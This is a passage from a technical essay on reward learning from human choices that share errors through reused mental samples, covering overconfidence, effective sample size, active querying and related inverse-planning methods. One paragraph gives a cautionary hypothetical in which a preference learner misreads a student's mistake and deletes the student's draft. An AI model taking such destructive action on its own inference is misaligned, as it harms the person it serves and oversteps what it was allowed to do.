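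Agreement fell as the repeats got further apart. The regression that Spicer and colleagues fitted implies that agreement was about seven percentage points higher between neighbouring rounds than between rounds eleven apart. If people had fixed preferences and drew fresh noise for every choice, the distance would make no difference. So something persists and fades, but it could be a reused sample, a remembered answer or a taste that drifts over time. A night's break made no further difference after accounting for the number of rounds in between, which counts against the idea that people draw one sample at the start of a session and keep it until the end.

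The experiment cannot detect sample reuse over a few minutes, because about 70 other choices separated each appearance of a pair from the next. It also cannot distinguish a lasting preference from a lasting mistake, since both make a person repeat the same choice.

People may also reuse a rule. In the first experiment, participants increasingly chose the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst payoff, and 88% of them moved further from maximizing expected value. In the second, participants increasingly chose the gamble whose worst payoff was less bad. Someone who follows such a rule makes related mistakes on new gambles, so asking her new questions doesn't produce independent answers.

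This makes consistency hard to interpret. *Repeated experience and consistent risk preferences* reports that people choose more consistently, with less noise, after repeating standard tests of risk attitude, and suggests that measurements taken after such practice may represent their preferences more accurately. Spicer and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because practice can also make people follow a poor shortcut more consistently.

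Reconsidering a choice seems to differ from repeating it. Benjamin and Fontana showed 596 students where their hypothetical retirement investments conflicted with axioms of expected utility over time, and let them change their answers. The new answers were more consistent with almost all the axioms. A person who learns that two of her answers conflict has a reason to think again instead of recalling what she thought before, though some students may have just wanted to look consistent.

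Other evidence shows that people do draw afresh. Vul and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler, in which people guessed the same obscure quantities more than once and the errors in their guesses behaved like independent draws. This doesn't mean that a person's errors have nothing in common. Suppose she believes that a quantity is probably between 20 and 40, when it is really 50. Two independent draws from that belief differ from each other, but both are too low. If her belief is off by an amount with variance A and each guess adds an independent error with variance E, the errors of her two guesses have a correlation of

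A / (A + E)

Averaging many guesses removes E and leaves A. Repeated guesses are therefore partly independent even when the draws themselves are fully so.

*Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* gives another reason to think that much of the noise is drawn fresh for each choice. It finds that when people read about gambles, recent models match their choices more often than the people themselves make the same choice again. Independent noise can explain this. If noise is independent, someone who agrees with herself on 76% of repeats takes her preferred gamble about 86% of the time, so a model that always names that gamble is right about 86% of the time. If she made the same errors every time, she would always agree with herself, and no model could do better.

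Overall, the evidence supports partial reuse of samples. Neighbouring answers to related questions share errors, some of which fade over a longer series while others remain. How strongly these errors correlate in a typical set of preference judgments is unknown, so it helps to work out the consequences of both a strong and a weak correlation.

### Twenty answers from one imagined day

Suppose a city planner shows a woman 20 pairs of journeys, each with one along the valley road and one along the hill road, and asks which she prefers in each pair. The valley road is better for her. She imagines a single day, which favours the valley road with probability 0.7, and bases all 20 answers on it.

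A softmax learner with β = 1 starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that the valley road is better by 1 unit and that it is worse by 1 unit. Under the first, it expects her to choose the valley road 73.1% of the time, and under the second, 26.9%. The ratio of the two is e, so each answer in favour of the valley road multiplies the odds by e. After 20 such answers, the odds are

e²⁰ ≈ 485 million to one

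She imagined only one day, so the 20 answers contain only one piece of evidence. A day that favours the valley road has probability 0.7 if that road is better and 0.3 if it is worse, so the correct odds that it is better are 7 to 3.

In the other 30% of cases, the learner is just as sure that the hill road is better. Log loss, the measure that Chan and colleagues used, penalizes such confident errors heavily. A learner that reports odds of 7 to 3 has an average loss of 0.61. One that ignores the answers and stays undecided has a loss of 0.69, and one that counts all 20 answers has a loss of 6.0. Counting just two of the answers as independent gives a loss of 0.73, which is worse than ignoring them all.

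Calibrating β does not solve this. With β set to 0.85, the learner would correctly infer odds of 7 to 3 from a single answer, but it would still infer odds of about 23 million to one from 20 identical answers. A β of 0.042 would give the right odds for those 20 answers, but it would give far too little weight to 20 answers from 20 different people.

Such confidence is also hard to undo. If the person imagines a different day the next morning and tells the learner that she prefers the hill road, the learner's odds fall only from 485 million to one to 178 million to one. Her correction carries as much evidence as all 20 answers from the day before, but the learner counts it as one answer against 20.

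### Fifty answers that have a little in common

Errors don't have to be identical to cause trouble. Suppose a company asks one annotator to compare 50 pairs of responses from a language model, and each pair of judgments has a correlation of ρ. If each judgment has variance v, the variance of their total is

nv + n(n − 1)ρv = nv × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

because there are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances to add up. A learner that assumes independence includes only the first term. With n = 50 and ρ = 0.2, its variance is too small by a factor of

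1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8

The effective number of choices, the number of independent choices that would be equally informative, is therefore 50/10.8, or about 4.6. The learner's intervals should be √10.8, or about 3.3, times as wide.

Suppose all 50 comparisons are between the same two styles of response, and the annotator prefers the first style in 35. With β = 1, a softmax learner estimates that the first style is better by 0.85 units, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.5. The wider interval runs from about −1.1 to 2.8. The normal approximation is poor with so little information, so this interval is only a rough guide, but the data clearly don't show which style the annotator values more.

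A little reuse of samples is enough to make the commuter's mistakes repeat. Under the table's assumptions, she recalls four days each morning and takes the valley road 84% of the time.

| Remembered days that stay the same | Correlation between two mornings | Effective number for 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| One | 0.12 | 7.5 |
| Two | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Three | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

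More mornings would barely help, because as n grows, the effective number n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, answers from one sitting can never be worth more than five independent ones, however many there are. The next table shows how the same number of answers is worth more when they are spread over several sittings, assuming that answers from different sittings are independent.

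| Answers | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 1,000 in one sitting | 5.0 |
| 50 in one sitting | 4.6 |
| 10 in each of 5 sittings | 17.9 |
| 5 in each of 10 sittings | 27.8 |
| 1 in each of 50 sittings | 50 |

Additional choices are more informative if the correlation fades quickly. In the earlier example of local sampling, where each imagined day had a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, 100 choices give about as much information as 16 independent ones, and 1,000 give about as much as 157. Long answering sessions are inefficient in this case, but they still add information. The slow fluctuations in people's time estimates fall between the two cases, because each estimate is related to many earlier ones.

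Ignoring the correlation also gives too much influence to annotators who answer many comparisons. A softmax fit that pools everyone's answers gives an annotator with 50 comparisons ten times the weight of one with five. If the correlation within each person's answers is 0.2, the first annotator's answers carry as much information as 4.6 independent comparisons and the second's as much as 2.8, so the first should have only about 1.7 times the weight.

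### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Repeated mistakes always make a learner too confident. Whether they also make its estimate wrong depends on who shares them.

Suppose 100 people each imagine one day and answer 20 questions from it. About 70 of them imagine a day that favours the valley road, so the learner gets roughly 1,400 answers for the valley road and 600 for the hill road. With β = 1, it estimates a gap of 0.85 units, the same as it would from 2,000 independent answers. But its 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.94 is too narrow, because the answers come from only 100 independent draws, which justify an interval of 0.42 to 1.27.

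A crowd can be accurate in this way even if its members are not. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) made this point about the experiment with baking times and other everyday quantities. A simple model could approximate the crowd's predictions even when each person in it knew only two cases.

A learner that estimates each person's reward separately gets no such benefit. Given 20 identical answers from each person, it would infer that 70 of the 100 people strongly prefer the valley road and the other 30 strongly prefer the hill road, although all of them have the same preference. If it adds half an imaginary choice of each road to each person's answers to keep its estimates finite, it estimates a gap of +3.7 for the first group and −3.7 for the second. The average across all 100 people is about 1.5, well above the 0.85 estimated from the pooled answers. Treating a lasting mistake as independent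 noise can therefore make people's preferences look more extreme and more varied than they are.

Errors that everyone shares are worse. Suppose the local radio station reports a flood in the valley, and all 100 people imagine a wet day. The learner then receives 2,000 answers for the wrong road, and asking another 100 listeners doesn't help. In general, let B be the variance of an error that everyone shares, A the variance of one that stays with a person, and E the variance of one that is new for each answer. If P people give m answers each, the variance of the average error is

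B + A/P + E/(Pm)

Collecting more answers per person reduces only the last term, while adding more people reduces the last two. The learner cannot reduce B without changing the questions or the population.

Sampling can produce all three kinds of error. People recall different random handfuls of memories, which contributes to A if a person reuses the same memories and to E if she draws new ones. Most people share a tendency to recall extreme events, which contributes to B. When Lieder and colleagues asked people how frequent murder is, they overestimated it on average, so averaging their answers did not remove the error.

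Even a small component shared across people's answers limits how much we can learn from a crowd. If the answers of different people have a correlation of 0.05, then 1,000 people who answer one question each provide less information than 20 independent people would.

### Learners that choose their next question

False confidence does more damage when a learner uses it to decide what to ask. Suppose the learner with two hypotheses and β = 1 stops asking once it is 95% sure. It then needs one road to lead by three answers, since e³ is about 20. If the person draws a fresh day for each answer, the formula for sampling until one option leads gives the chance that the learner picks the wrong road:

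0.3³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 7%

This is slightly above the intended 5%, because β = 1 overstates how informative each answer is. If she bases all her answers on a single imagined day, the learner picks the wrong road 30% of the time. It also stops sooner, because identical answers reach the threshold after three questions, while independent answers would take 6.4 on average.

A stricter threshold does not fix this. To be 99.9% sure, the learner needs a lead of seven. That lowers the error rate to about 0.3% if the answers are independent, but the rate stays at 30% if they all come from one imagined day, because the four extra answers repeat the first three.

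The same overconfidence makes the learner choose its next questions badly. Many learners ask next about whatever they are least sure of. Suppose one person has given three identical answers about the valley and hill roads, all based on a single imagined day. Three other people, each with an independent sample, have split two to one over a different pair of roads. If a single sample is right 70% of the time in both cases, the odds that the majority answer is right are 7 to 3 for each pair, so the learner should be equally unsure about both. Instead it estimates odds of 20 to 1 for the first pair and 2.7 to 1 for the second, and asks about the second. It may never ask about the first pair again, and then later data cannot correct the mistake.

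A learner that does return to a topic may choose a question that produces the same error again. Follow-up questions often build on earlier ones, as the question about C or R built on the question about C. Dasgupta and colleagues found that people recall an earlier answer when questions are related in this way. The learner then sees two answers that support each other, although the second depends partly on the first.

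A learner can make matters worse by repeating questions and giving more weight to people who answer the same way twice. Someone who imagines a new day each time, and is right 70% of the time, repeats her answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Someone who reuses the same imagined day always repeats her answer, and is also right 70% of the time. The learner would give the second person more weight, although ten of her answers to a question contain less information than two from the first person.

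## Tests that tell the models apart and learners that use them

Identical answers cannot show whether a person has a strong preference or is stuck on one imagined day. An experimenter can learn more by changing one feature of a choice and leaving the rest alone. The table shows five such changes to the commuter's choice. In the softmax model, β stays at the value that fits her original choices. The fixed sampler always recalls the same number of days, and the adaptive sampler recalls as many as are worth the earlier deduction of 0.03 units each.

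| Change | Softmax | Fixed sample size | Adaptive sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all payoffs by ten | Better road almost always, up from 84% | 84%, as before | 98% |
| Double the spread, keep the averages | 84%, as before | 69% | 64% |
| Double the loss from an accident on the shortcut | Takes the shortcut 5% of the time, down from 27% | 95%, as before | 95%, or 82% if the larger loss makes her recall 20 days |
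| Add a copy of the hill road when both roads are equally good | Valley road 33%, down from 50% | 50%, if she judges all roads on the same days | 50%, on the same condition |
| Ask the same question twice | Answers agree 73% of the time, whether minutes or a week apart | 100% in one sitting if she reuses her days, 73% a week apart | 87% in one sitting if she adds four days to the first four, 73% a week apart |

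In the second row, the adaptive sampler does worse than the fixed one because each recalled day is now less informative, so sampling stops after two days. About 60 choices at each spread would separate softmax from fixed sampling by two standard errors.

The third row assumes that she recalls accidents as often as they happen. A utility-weighted sampler with five samples would take the shortcut 6% of the time after the change, down from 21%, which is very close to what softmax predicts. The last two rows test whether she shares samples between options or between questions. If she draws fresh days for each road and each answer, these two tests cannot distinguish her from a softmax chooser.

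### What else could produce the same results

Curved utility can hide the effect of larger payoffs. If utility is logarithmic, softmax predicts no change in the first experiment, just as fixed sampling does. The experimenter can avoid this problem by paying people in chances to win a single prize. Under expected utility theory, a 20% chance is worth twice as much as a 10% chance, however the person values money.

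Random slips can also be mistaken for sampling errors. An adaptive sampler who is right 98% of the time has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 150 choices, but so does anyone who presses the wrong button 2% of the time. A few choices between a road and a plainly worse one would show how often a person slips. Group averages can't separate these cases, because seven people who never err and one who always recalls four days also average 98%.

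In the second experiment, a cautious person may simply dislike the less predictable road. Busemeyer controlled for this by pairing each gamble with sure payoffs above and below its average. Wilcox recommended a softmax that rescales utility to the range of payoffs, and this model also predicts more mistakes when the range widens. The experimenter can test for this by making the best and worst days more common without changing their values, which raises the spread but not the range.

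Doubling the loss from an accident might not change the commuter's choice, either because she finds both losses equally ruinous or because she doesn't know about the accidents. Reminding her of the accidents just before she chooses would help distinguish these explanations. If she has already weighed them, the reminder should make little difference, but if they were missing from her sample, she should now refuse the shortcut. The reminder may also make her give accidents too much weight, so her new choice may not reflect her true preference.

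In the copied-road test, a group in which half the people always prefer the valley and half always prefer the hills would produce the same totals as sampling. Repeating the choice with the same person separates the two explanations, because someone with a fixed preference won't switch between valley and hills. People may also group roads that look alike, so the experimenter should include neighbouring roads with unrelated traffic and distant roads that flood on the same days.

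The commuter's answers could agree within a sitting because she remembers her earlier answer or is in a passing mood, and they could differ between sittings because she has learned something. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that several earlier models of imperfect choosers assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed over time. The experimenter can reduce learning by giving no feedback between sittings. To test whether the commuter is reusing a mental image, the experimenter can follow the question about roads with one about whether to take an umbrella. If she still has a wet day in mind, she should be unusually likely both to avoid the valley road, which is slow in the wet, and to take the umbrella.

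Telling the models apart would be easier if researchers could see the samples, as they can when people press buttons to see payoffs before choosing. The dataset for *Centaur* (2024), a model trained to predict human behaviour, includes 79 such experiments, with 3,942 participants and 1,015,249 choices. These data can show how people choose from a known sample, but not which parts of it they recall.

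### A likelihood for one sitting

Suppose a learner knows from traffic records that σ is 2. In one sitting, it asks the commuter whether she would pay various tolls, measured in units of utility, to use the valley road instead of the hill road. She recalls k days once, averages the valley road's lead over them, and pays any toll below that average. Let a be the highest toll she accepts and b the lowest she refuses. The likelihood of all her answers together is the probability that her average fell between a and b:

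P(answers | Δ, k) = Φ(√k (b − Δ) / σ) − Φ(√k (a − Δ) / σ)

Suppose the learner asks about 20 tolls, from 0.8 to 2.7 in steps of 0.1, and she pays every toll up to 1.7 and refuses the rest. A sampling learner with k = 4 estimates Δ at 1.75, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 3.7. A softmax learner with β = 1.67 makes the same estimate, but its interval is 1.2 to 2.3, which excludes the true gap of 1. If the softmax learner also fits β, its estimate of β grows without limit, as it does whenever a single cutoff separates the tolls she pays from those she refuses. It then assigns all its probability to gaps between 1.7 and 1.8.

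The learner needs more sittings to infer k. If she draws new days each time, the toll at which she switches varies between sittings with variance σ²/k. After ten sittings, the learner's estimate of that variance has a standard error of about 47%, so k remains very uncertain. If the learner doesn't know σ either, it can estimate only the ratio σ²/k, but with tolls that ratio is enough to estimate Δ.

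For other questions, the learner can use the earlier formula for choices made from one shared sample s, with an added sum over the sample size:

P(answers | r) = Σₖ P(k) Σₛ P(s | k) Πᵢ P(cᵢ | r, s)

The product covers the answers from one sitting, and the learner multiplies the results across sittings. If k is a lasting trait, the learner has to multiply across sittings before summing over k. The model also needs a small chance of a random slip. Without it, the learner would rule out every possible reward if a commuter refused a toll of 1.7 but accepted 1.8.

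### Fitting a model that has no formula

The sum over samples usually has no simple formula, but the learner can estimate it by simulation. For each candidate reward, it draws many sets of remembered days, computes the probability of all the person's answers given each set, and averages these probabilities.

Some models are too complicated even for that and can only produce simulated answers. The learner could count how often these match the real ones, but the logarithm of that count is a poor estimate. If an answer has a 1% probability, 100 simulations will miss it 37% of the time, and the estimated log-likelihood is then minus infinity. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) describes a way round this. The learner keeps simulating until it gets a match. If the match comes on attempt K, the estimate is

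−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if K is 1. Averaged over many runs, this equals the true log-probability exactly. An unlikely answer takes many attempts, since the average number is one divided by its probability.

*The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) presents an R package for simulating such people. It includes the local samplers described earlier and the autocorrelated Bayesian sampler. Simulated people can draw a fixed number of samples or continue until one answer is far enough ahead. An experimenter could use the package to work out what results to expect if samples are correlated before running the five tests.

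To fit these models, Castillo and colleagues compare summaries of simulated and real data. For example, if a roll of several dice adds up to 11, one can estimate the number of dice by repeatedly rolling a random number of them and keeping only the rolls that add up to 11. They apply this method to data from people who tried to name heights at random, using 10,000 simulations for each of six samplers. Even a machine-learning version of the method misidentified the sampler behind about 28% of simulated sequences that it had not trained on. The package's examples concern estimates, probability judgments and perceptual choices, so they don't test whether a learner could recover what someone values.

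### Learners with a hidden budget or habit

Earlier work also inferred preferences from the choices of people who make systematic errors. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled people who hold false beliefs or discount the future inconsistently, and used those models to infer preferences from choices. Human participants who were shown the same choices also explained them by such errors.

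The closest existing method to inferring k along with the reward comes from Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. They assume that each action follows a search of limited length, and they sum over the possible lengths:

P(action | reward) = Σ_b P(b) × P(action | reward, b)

where b is the budget, such as the number of steps a person looks ahead. A search with a budget of 20 passes through all the smaller budgets on the way, so computing all of them costs no more than computing the largest. The same saving applies to a sampler. The first four days in a simulated run of sixteen are also a valid sample of four.

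Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The method predicted 44% of the agents' actions, compared with 20% for softmax with a fitted β. It also recovered the agents' budgets, the number of steps they looked ahead, almost perfectly, while the fitted β hardly differed between short-sighted and far-sighted agents. But the agents followed the same model the learner assumed. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so the learner could still get the reward wrong even with the right model and nearly perfect budgets.

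The gains on human data were small. In 948 games where one player described a colour for another to pick out, the method identified the target 84.0% of the time when budgets varied with players' skill, compared with 83.9% for a fitted β. When budgets varied with difficulty instead, the fitted β did better, at 83.5% compared with 82.7%. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves by inferring how many positions a player examines, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied a different search parameter. Inferred budgets rose with players' ratings and with the time allowed, as expected. The chess test assumed that players wanted to win and used position values learned beforehand, so it didn't test whether the method can infer an unknown reward.

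This method draws a new budget for every action, so it still treats a repeated mistake as many independent ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, by Laidlaw and Dragan, addresses that problem. It applies the softmax formula to whole policies instead of separate actions:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

In their example, a person walks to work by route A for four days, although route B is better. For the fifth day, the policy model predicts route A, but softmax still predicts route B because her earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

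In a simple version with two habits, the commuter takes either the valley road or the hill road on 99% of mornings, and the valley habit has a prior probability of 84%. After one morning on the hill road, the policy model predicts a 94% chance of the hill road the next day, while softmax still predicts 16%. The policy model also limits false confidence. If the learner is deciding whether the valley road is better or worse by 1 unit, the policy model multiplies the odds by about 5.3 in total after 100 identical mornings, while softmax multiplies them by about 5.3 for each morning.

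Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy model on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. Softmax predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The policy model did nearly as well as a program trained on other people's games, and it adapted to each player in under three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan gave it the reward throughout and left reward inference to future work. The model would need a new policy for each sitting to represent a person who imagines new days each time.

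More recent methods infer limits on planning or attention. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) inverts a planner of limited rationality to infer the intent behind a few demonstrations given to a robot. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models drivers who may fail to notice hazards, and compares this with ordinary reward learning that can add a bonus for driving over ice, and so could mistake a driver's inattention for a preference for ice.

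In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the planning horizon vary from moment to moment. They tested their method on 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. It correctly predicted 65% of actions in the first task and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. Directly imitating the participants gave better predictions, at 69% and 79%, but doesn't produce a reward.

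The rewards changed much less than the predictions. The rewards learned by the two methods correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86, close to the 0.80 and 0.87 between repeated runs of the new method. Better predictions are therefore weak evidence of a better reward. The new method also took more than four times as much computing time per training round.

### Cheaper repairs

A learner that has records of the payoffs can keep softmax and set β = c/σ for each pair of options, where σ is the pair's payoff spread. It then fits the single number c instead of a separate β for every context. In the earlier example of the motorway, the back road and the coast road, the true gaps are 1, 11 and 10 minutes. With this change, the learner estimates gaps in the ratio 1 to 11.1 to 10.9 and correctly ranks the motorway first. The method doesn't help with rare accidents, because σ doesn't describe what a small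 sample leaves out.

A learner can also easily reduce its false confidence if it records who answered and when. Suppose a person gives ten answers in each of ten sittings, and chooses the valley road every time in seven sittings and never in the other three. If the learner treats these as 100 independent answers, its estimate that she chooses the valley road 70% of the time has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If it treats each sitting as one observation, the standard error rises to about 15 points. Statisticians call this clustering the standard errors. It corrects the standard error but doesn't change the estimate, and it is unreliable with only a few sittings.

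Response times can help to identify close calls. In the drift-diffusion model with thresholds at +θ and −θ, the average final value of the evidence is both θ times the average choice, coded +1 or −1, and the gap times the average time, so

gap = θ × average choice / average time

Choices alone determine only the product of θ and the gap. If the commuter chooses the better road equally often in two pairs but takes four times as long to decide in the second, the model implies that the second gap is half as large and that she required twice as much evidence.

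*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this kind of model for reward learning, and notes that the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if the learner ignores response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new person from examples, without retraining. It finds that yes-or-no preferences are not always enough for this, and that adding response times solves this problem. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people also use response times to judge the strength of others' preferences, including in bargaining games.

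This assumes that the noise has a fixed size. If the noise comes from the payoffs, we can infer only the gap divided by σ from response times, so an unpredictable road can still make the options seem closer in value than they are. A person who always recalls four days takes equally long over easy and hard choices, so her response times contain no information about the gap. Response times also include reading time, which is longer for long texts whatever the reader thinks of them.

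For rare losses, the most promising fix is to ask about the outcome separately. The learner could ask the commuter how many trips on her slower usual road she would accept to avoid one certain accident. If each trip is worth −1 unit to her and she would accept up to 200, the learner can combine that answer with the true accident rate and conclude that the shortcut is worth −1.01. She doesn't have to remember that accidents happen, because the learner mentions one when asking. But the calculation leaves out any attitude she has to risk itself, and she may still misjudge what an accident would be like.

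The wording of such questions matters. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests that people can judge either how good a decision was or how well it turned out, and that training or the interface may influence which they judge. Someone who watches a lucky drive along the shortcut might approve of the result but think the decision was reckless.

### Objections to a sampling likelihood

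A more flexible model of the person gives the learner more ways to explain the same choices. Suppose the commuter's switching point averages 1.75 over hundreds of sittings. Her answers fit equally well whether the valley road is worth 1.75 units more to her, or is worth 1 unit more and she recalls its good days too often. Tasks with a known reward could reveal this bias, but only if she makes the same kind of error in those tasks as in this one. Shah and colleagues relied on this assumption but call it a strong one, because people may have different habits for different tasks.

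Assuming the wrong sampling model can also do more harm than assuming softmax. Suppose an accident on the shortcut is a scrape that costs the commuter only 20 units. The shortcut is then worth 0.79 units on average, and she takes it 95% of the time after weighing everything correctly. A softmax learner with the right β, about 3.8, would infer the loss of 20. A learner that assumes she recalled five random days would conclude only that the loss exceeds 4. If its initial estimate of the loss were 200, it would keep that estimate and steer her away from a shortcut that is worth taking.

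Shah and colleagues give an example of how a wrong explanation of someone's mistake could lead a learner to do harm. A student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to impatience instead of poor planning could infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

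An estimated sample size also means little if the model used to estimate it predicts poorly. Decision by Sampling did badly in Plonsky and colleagues' model comparison, and in its best-fitting version a single favourable comparison decided each choice.

A learner that only has to predict choices may not need a theory of how people choose. In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated people who followed five decision rules, including one that accumulates evidence over time. More flexible learners generally predicted these people's choices better than logistic regression. The comparison didn't measure whether any learner recovered what the simulated people valued.

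If an outcome appears in none of a person's samples, changing its utility changes none of her choices, so the likelihood of her choices is the same whatever that utility is. Even if a learner had a perfect model of her sampling, its belief about that utility would not change, however many choices it saw.
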